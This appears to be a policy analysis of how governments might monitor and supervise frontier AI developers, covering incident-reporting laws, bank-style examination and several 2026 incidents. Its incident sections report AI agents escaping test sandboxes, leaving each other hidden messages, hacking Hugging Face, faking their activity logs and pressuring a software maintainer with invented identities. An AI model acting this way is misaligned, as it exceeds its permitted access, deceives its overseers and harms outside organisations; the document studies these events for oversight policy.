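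Barnett recommends that governments track chips and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware. He also recommends some restrictions. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, since they could rent computing power instead, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. Winter and Bullock also want to preserve options, but they oppose a treaty prohibiting frontier development, which is close to the restraint Barnett wants to keep possible. Someone who thinks such a treaty would never be justified has less reason to accept monitoring and restrictions meant to keep it possible.

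### When information is worth collecting

All of these proposals rest on the value of information. A fact is worth collecting only if it could change a decision and arrives while that decision is still open. Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as the reduction of uncertainty, but reducing uncertainty is not enough to make monitoring worthwhile, because a government could learn a great deal about AI and still do what it would have done anyway.

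A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of the information. Let *p* be the probability that a new model is dangerous, *L* the harm it would then cause, and *K* the cost of a precaution that prevents the harm. A test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the government would otherwise do nothing, and takes the precaution whenever the test raises an alarm, the test is worth

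*V = psL − [ps + (1 − p)f]K*.

The first term is the expected harm that the test prevents, and the second is the expected cost of responding to its alarms.

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model could help criminals do $100 billion of damage to hospital networks, and emergency repairs would cost $10 billion. Without a test, the repairs aren't worth making, because the expected damage is only $5 billion. The table shows the value of three tests before subtracting their cost.

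| Test | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Value if officials act on every alarm | Value if they can ignore alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Good | 80% | 10% | $2.65 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Poor | 80% | 50% | −$1.15 billion | $0 |

The poor test catches as many dangerous models as the good one, but a model that sets off its alarm has only about an 8% chance of being dangerous. Officials should ignore the alarm, which makes the test worthless, and if they respond to it they will be worse off than with no test.

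If the good test's result arrives in time in only half of cases, and officials act on only half of the timely alarms, the test's value falls further, to about $660 million. That is still far more than the reports would cost the companies. The case for cheap reporting therefore holds even if the government fails fairly often, provided the reports are informative.

The result is more sensitive to how rare the danger is. If the chance that the model is dangerous were 0.5% instead of 5%, even an alarm from the good test would raise it only to about 4%. That is too low to justify $10 billion of repairs, but it might easily justify a second test for $10 million. Weak information becomes useful when officials have an inexpensive way to act on it, which is a good reason for Easterly to give her official the power to order more testing.

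The model fits Barnett's argument less well. A record of where chips are may give no warning, but it keeps restraint feasible by preventing *K* from becoming impossibly high before a warning comes. But Barnett also says that nobody can see the points of no return in advance, so a government can't tell whether it still has a choice. He concludes that it should act early. That is a reason to start tracking chips now, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend or when restrictions would be premature.

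### Who would decide

Whittlestone and Clark don't name a decision-maker. They warn that a government might set up a measurement office with no connection to policymakers, and suggest starting with small projects that a particular department has asked for. Such projects would help with questions officials already have, but might not help with a danger that no department has thought of.

Winter and Bullock rely on agencies supervised by elected politicians. Their plan to postpone rules works only if someone can make rules quickly when the time comes, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also decline to recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. Congress could avoid the delay by following one of their suggestions and passing conditional rules now, which would take effect only after a specified event, such as a model passing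 a dangerous capability test. But Congress would then have to predict which event mattered, which requires some of the forecasting that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

Easterly's plan would be faster because one official would be responsible, but it would depend heavily on that person's judgement. The Super Intelligence Force spreads responsibility more widely. It has four leaders and reports to both the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Barnett's approach would need the most agreement, because he thinks lasting restraint would require the United States and China to verify each other's compliance.

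### Whether collecting information creates pressure to use it

Critics worry that a government that watches developers will find reasons to control them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and tests don't lend themselves to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can restrain an overzealous agency. In a later article, Bullock (2026) concedes he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

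The value-of-information model supports part of the criticism. Apart from the cost of collecting it, information cannot harm a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. But an official who wrongly ignores an alarm may lose a career, while one who imposes an unnecessary $10 billion precaution may suffer no consequences. An official facing these incentives is likely to act on every alarm, which is how the poor test does harm in the table. Easterly wants some of this pressure, since her council is meant to force decisions before the evidence is complete.

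Events in late 2026 suggest how quickly government control can follow the collection of information. The Super Intelligence Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. By 4 December, it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. The incident reports may have contributed to this requirement, but the Hugging Face hack had already created demand for action.

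Governments act even when they are poorly informed. State attorneys general took action against OpenAI over the hack with no monitoring programme to inform them. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that governments without good information would be surprised by AI and pass hurried, imprecise laws. Information can also show that a restriction is unnecessary, as it did with GPT-2.

A government could reduce the pressure by deciding in advance how it would respond to each kind of result. A first alarm might lead only to a second test, and the government might impose a costly restriction only if the second test confirmed the first. An official who followed that rule and turned out to be wrong would have a defence.

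## The case for standing supervision of developers

Supervision combines the early information that supporters of monitoring want with legal powers like those used in enforcement. Because supervisors deal with a company continuously, they can start with a question and escalate gradually to an order. When they receive an alarming test result, they can choose a response between ignoring it and imposing a $10 billion precaution. Most proposals to supervise AI developers borrow from finance, especially banking.

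### How bank supervision works

A company in the United States needs a charter to operate as a bank, and a chartered bank must accept examination. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, resident examiners work all year, often from an office in the bank's building. They read loan files, risk reports and board minutes without needing a warrant or suspicion of wrongdoing. Peter Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of his research for the think tank GovAI, that supervisors can also interview employees at every level and evaluate new products before they go on sale.

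Examiners grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. The grade is confidential, and the bank may not publish it. Depositors who learned of a bad grade might withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the examiners.

When examiners find a defect, they usually record it as a "matter requiring attention". The bank must reply with a plan and a date for fixing it, and the examiners later check the work. If the bank doesn't fix the defect, the agency can negotiate a private agreement with its board, and then issue a public order that a court will enforce. It can also fine the bank or remove its executives. In the worst cases, the bank can lose its deposit insurance or its charter. Few cases go that far, partly because a poor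 grade raises a bank's insurance premiums and can block a merger. The process can stall, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved findings when it failed in 2023.

Larkfield, the invented developer with the unusually large training run, shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a resident examiner reads in an engineers' chat channel that a test agent has reached a server outside its test environment. She asks for the logs and learns that the test agents share a password with the company's main systems. She records a confidential finding, and Larkfield promises to replace the password within 30 days. On day 31 the agents are still using the old one, so her agency orders Larkfield to stop testing them until it makes the change. Nobody has suffered harm, so a state attorney general would have had little to sue over. A monitoring office might have noticed the problem, but it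 could only have warned somebody else about it.

### When supervision is justified

Larkfield's examiner has a lot of power, and no rule told her which passwords to ask about. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's full article from 2025, concludes that governments should grant such discretion only under three conditions:

- No other kind of regulation could achieve the government's aim.
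- The aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve the aim.

Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The technology changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The most serious risks are still speculative, so a government needs a way to watch them without restricting useful products too early. Developers know more than officials, but the same is true in aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where governments already supervise companies. Supervisors could also learn what a developer's unreleased models can do and how the company uses them, which customers and courts usually can't.

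Under his scheme, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports and, if something worried them, request more documents or observe meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. A delay could also give institutions such as hospitals time to prepare for a new capability.

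The third condition is the hardest to meet. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but nobody has an equivalent number for the danger of an AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its severe-risk tests and outside audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. Without such methods, an examiner could still catch obvious faults, such as test agents sharing a password with the main systems, but she would have less basis for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

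Without an agreed measure, developers may also struggle to tell what will satisfy their supervisors. Wills acknowledges this and warns that officials could make arbitrary decisions, expand their remit or attract hackers to the secrets they hold. Banks have also complained about supervisors' discretion. In October 2025, two American bank regulators proposed limiting supervisors' findings mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances.

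The first condition is also debatable, because reporting rules like those Winter and Bullock propose might supply much of the same information with less discretion. But such rules would not let anyone order Larkfield to change its passwords, and a specific rule about passwords would not cover the next weakness.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Wills suggests a compute threshold as one way to decide who needs supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead apply the law to companies based on their characteristics, regardless of the size of any one model. Their sample wording covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI.

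They think training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it uses more compute to think about each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Training compute is also hard to define. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed runs, the compute that produced artificial training data, and any learning that continues after release. Each decision would give companies a chance to stay just under the limit.

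A law could instead apply to any model with a specified dangerous capability. But a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for that capability, and the public depends heavily on developers to look.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that no test of a single model would reveal. A foreign government might steal the algorithm behind a future model, or an employee might sabotage a developer's security systems. A developer might also have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each could look acceptable alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

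They compare AI with banking and medicines. Once a drug company has shipped a pill, the company can't usually make that pill riskier by something it does later. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Frontier AI resembles the financial product, because a widely used model faces new attacks all the time and its safety depends on how well the developer keeps responding. (They reject regulation of each use of AI for a different reason, which is that it burdens too many people. They argue that a bill in Texas could have required a small business to write a risk assessment before advertising a job on social media.)

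A spending threshold has a weakness too, because it rests on the assumption that only rich companies can build dangerous models. It handles cheap training runs better than SB 1047 did, because it counts the whole research budget. But it would miss a small company that stole a frontier model or used better methods to build an equivalent for far less money. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, which seems right for now. They take no position on what the law should require of those companies, so their argument helps a government decide where to send examiners but not what powers to give them.

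### Who would do the supervising

Bank examiners are public officials, and some proposals for AI would follow that example. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted the testing agency to be able to block releases from its first day. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

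A public agency can compel a company to cooperate and doesn't need the company's fees. But it has to hire people whom developers would pay much more. Wills hopes that some will accept lower pay to serve the public and have real authority. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be quicker to set up than a market of private assessors.

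In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

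An industry body could pay well and start without waiting for Congress. But FINRA is powerful because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. A developer could leave a voluntary body as soon as its model failed a test. FINRA can also discipline one of its roughly 3,000 member firms without endangering its budget, whereas an AI body might get most of its money from half a dozen companies.

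Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 for a third choice, in which government-backed outside evaluators would investigate incidents. A few of them would also work permanently inside each developer, reading its internal messages and logs and talking to its executives. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Leicht focuses on the company, because a developer may make a dangerous decision about training long before there is a finished model to test.

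He thinks outside evaluators already have expertise that the government lacks. They also have a rapport with developers' safety teams, who he expects would stop talking if National Security Agency officials joined their chat channels. He adds that if evaluators are independent of any one department, their skills will be preserved whichever part of the administration wins control of AI policy. Finally, he considers this kind of access too intrusive for officials to have directly, and says America should not copy the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside companies.

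The evaluators could not give orders. They would report to the government, which would decide what to do, and they would have an official to call if a developer seemed about to cause a catastrophe. Leicht preferred a law but doubted that Congress would pass one in time, so he proposed starting with phone calls from the White House that developers would be reluctant to refuse. Relying on the White House weakens his argument about political distance, because if evaluators investigate whatever it asks about, their independence from the government's chain of command is mainly formal.

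Leicht also says an industry body could set the standards and appoint the evaluators, although he reports that many observers expect one to be weak or never to appear. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would combine public rules with private assessment and have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

### The problem of capture

All these arrangements risk capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee. An examiner may hope for a job at the company, or depend on its staff to explain systems she doesn't understand. She may also come to like the people she works with there. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks.

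Outside evaluators may be more vulnerable, because the rapport that gets them information also makes them less willing to confront their hosts. Leicht replies that the danger is greatest while developers can choose whether to admit evaluators. Once the government required access, evaluators would not need to be as friendly. He accepts that social pressure would remain and suggests rotating staff and building up more evaluation organisations. He also concedes that the government would need some expertise of its own to oversee the evaluators, and calls this an open problem.

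His reply is only partly convincing. A legal requirement would stop a developer from refusing every evaluator, but the developer could still hire the most lenient one unless someone else chose. Rotation would also sacrifice some of the familiarity he counts as an advantage. American banking law has a more targeted remedy for one form of capture, barring senior examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the agency.

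### The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's November plan

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create something like bank supervision with private examiners, called independent verification organisations. It combines a compute threshold with the company-based approach, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
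|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

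The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its own safety framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough, and could see unredacted records on request. It would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to judge that answer. The company would also have to send the department its own account within 30 days of receiving the report.

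A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk from a model would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days on a full one. A company that defied the order could face fines of $10 million a day.

This omits much of the middle of the banking process. A verifier could recommend repairs but not order them, and the secretary's emergency power would not cover a problem like Larkfield's shared password unless it threatened an imminent catastrophe. The standard is also loose, because the bill treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer that expected its model to cure major diseases could defend a very large risk. Officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower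 them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to build.

The bill addresses capture. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

That threat may be too weak on its own. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth $20 million in future profit. A harsh report on one of them carries a 10% chance of losing that client, an expected cost of $2 million. A soft report carries a 1% chance that the model later fails and the government revokes the verifier's licence, costing it all four clients. That expected cost is only $800,000, so the verifier is better off writing a soft report. If officials repeated one assessment in ten and revoked the licence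 of any verifier they caught writing a soft report, the expected cost of doing so would rise to more than $8 million. The July text would let officials order repeat assessments at any time, but they would need enough experts to recognise a soft report.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July and went to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. By 4 December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, had not formally signed on to the new version. The original would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision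 leaves stronger state laws in place.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would give evaluators time to act on what they found. Under the FRONTIER Act's July timetable, a company could receive a report and answer it within 30 days, so the wait would allow at least one full round of report and response.

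The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would let the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. In early December it was still a discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on private verifiers. Congress had passed none of these bills.

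The White House has moved faster, but without a law. In September, six companies signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they later agreed to form internal safety teams by 31 December, also the deadline for hiring the auditors, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

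## Whether a response after an incident comes in time

Without a federal law, frontier developers' main legal duties after an incident come from American states and the European Union. These laws set reporting deadlines that generally run from the day the company discovers the incident. In the best-documented case of 2026, the attack had been over for a week when the company realised that its own agents were responsible.

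### The legal deadlines

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for companies that sign it. The California row below is based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

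| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
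| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ far more than the deadlines. California can fine only "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a single $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with worldwide sales of $30 billion, the maximum European fine would be $900 million. But the European Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack.

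California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model count only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The third kind is catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. Only the fourth can apply before harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

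Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They object that under such a law, governments mostly receive reports of disasters they would hear about anyway. The reports can also be very short. In California, a developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of the model.

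### What SB 53 has shown so far

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws to use. In their November study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. They conclude that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

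Events in the summer of 2026 support that conclusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and none of these incidents triggered California's AI law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

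Outsiders can't yet answer her question. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. If the summary contains few reports, it won't show whether companies had few incidents to report or failed to report some.

The official's reading of the law is also open to dispute. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company, partly because nobody had said whether the agents tried to hide what they did. The research nonprofit METR later investigated and found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. A regulator would still have to find that the hack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. But OpenAI called the incident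 a "warning shot" for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which suggests that the risk had increased.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, since SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behaviour increased the risk of critical harm. But the increase had to be demonstrable, so officials might have had much the same argument.

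On 18 November, a state report recommended correcting California's law by adding wider incident reporting, mandatory outside oversight and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations came 120 days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and legislators still have to turn them into law.

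### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The hack grew out of tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do, and had placed the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some agents went looking for the answers elsewhere.

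OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. By late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff traced the activity to the test but decided it could continue. In early July, the agents were so active that an internal service crashed, and on 5 July responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service.

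The response was fairly quick and fixed the weaknesses that the responders had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, but on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by a different route.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the daily totals to 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, including the preparations outside Hugging Face. That is an average of one every 22 seconds. Most failed, but together they produced a way in, according to Fortune (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for production systems.

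Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

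On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alarm went off at OpenAI. The agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems, where a monitoring tool detected their unusual use of credentials. While investigating this activity, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies matched their evidence.

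OpenAI therefore connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after they entered and 23 days after the June alarm. It might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might eventually have made the connection itself.

Stopping the agents for good took more time. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July and shut down one more version it had missed on 29 July. A government with the power to order an immediate shutdown would have faced the same problem, since a company can't switch off a model until it knows everywhere the model is running. California's recommendation that companies verify their shutdown procedures in advance may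 be as important as the power to order a shutdown.

The state attorneys general acted quickly by legal standards. They sent a joint letter 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and California sued 118 days after it. These actions may make another hack less likely, but they could not have limited this one.

OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects a problem, and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it, according to CyberScoop. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 80 actions in 30 minutes, which is still a lot but a small fraction of the attack's 17,613. Only controls inside the company can work at that speed, so a government that wants a response within minutes has to check beforehand that those controls exist and work.

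### When a report could have helped

A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face if the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. The attack was already over by then, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Starting the period earlier would have made more difference. The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report if the law had required a report whenever agents got around the controls on a test. The date depends on which discovery counted.

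| Discovery that starts the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| First security alarm, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Responders find the administrator-level break-in, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

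The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. Any of the three earlier discoveries would have produced a report before then under a 72-hour or five-day rule. California's 15 days would have been too slow for the June and July discoveries, in the first case by a single day. (SB 53 also has large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but normally only every three months.)

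Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. They would allow more time for reports on many of these events, including ones like the Hugging Face hack, so that companies can concentrate on the fix. Where rapid reporting would interfere with repairs, they also suggest a simple notice first and the details later. The table is a reason to use that two-stage approach widely. A two-line notice on 30 June would have taken OpenAI very little effort, whereas a full report two weeks later would have come after the break-in.

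A notice helps only if the recipient can act on it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law. Officials would also have known less than OpenAI's responders, who looked at the June alarm and let the test continue.

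The most realistic benefit might have come inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July break-in did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, even though another team had seen it in May. If somebody had been responsible for preparing a notice to the state, they might have asked both teams what they knew. A company could get this modest benefit without any law, but OpenAI had not done so.

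The European category for cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, is the closest match among existing rules. OpenAI may have owed a report under it by 25 July. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and an internal prototype did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

### The UK government's own test

UK AISI, a government body, had a similar incident in its own research systems that month. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that 17 of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious, which Easterly cited in her proposal, was Mythos 5's attack on a public software project. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code despite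 pressure from identities the agent had invented, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately. But the agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to complete it legitimately.

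UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July. That was very fast containment, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, and the alarm came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network.

UK AISI was better placed than an outside regulator to catch the incident early. It ran the test, held the complete records, employed specialists in dangerous AI behaviour and could stop the test without asking a company or a court. It still found out late, because it had the records but did not check them in time. The institute has since said it will introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

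### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The US government can act much faster than the state attorneys general did. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public model, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone.

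Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble before the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. The public still doesn't know the technical details or whether anyone independent checked them. Anthropic said that the commerce secretary's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

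The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

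It is unclear whether the law allows such an order. An export normally involves sending something to a foreign person or country. When someone abroad types a question into a model on an American server, the server sends them an answer but not the model itself. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

In late June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, among other commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

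Critics objected more to the process than to government action itself. Just Security complained that one-off private directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Rasser noted that the Pentagon had already quarrelled with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk, so an observer might reasonably suspect personal animosity. But his main objection is that, even if the evidence was good, the government should have had an established way to check it and a choice of proportionate remedies. He wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI.

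### Whether better information would have changed the order

The government issued the June order in response to a report of something that might go wrong, rather than to actual harm. Supporters of proactive monitoring want governments to act on such reports. But the government had no regular process for interpreting the report, and it used a legal tool made for other purposes.

If officials had already tried similar jailbreaks on other leading models, they would have known whether Fable 5 was unusually vulnerable. If three competing models had the same flaw, taking Fable 5 offline would have done little for security, since attackers could use the others. If only Anthropic's models had it, and the jailbreak gave real help to hackers, a quick restriction would have been easier to defend.

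Better information might also have ended the order sooner. If a standing test team had needed three days to confirm the flaw and check a repair, the models could have returned in one-sixth of the time. In late June the government allowed selected users to regain access to Mythos 5, and it might have done so on the first day if a list of trusted users had already existed.

The choice of remedy would still have been a problem. Export law controls who may receive something, so its natural remedy is to bar foreigners from access. A well-informed official had no obvious statute for ordering Anthropic to repair one safeguard within 48 hours. She could have asked for the repair and threatened a licence requirement, but the result would have depended on negotiation. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would give officials a clearer legal basis, but it would not help if the flaw was serious without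 being catastrophic.

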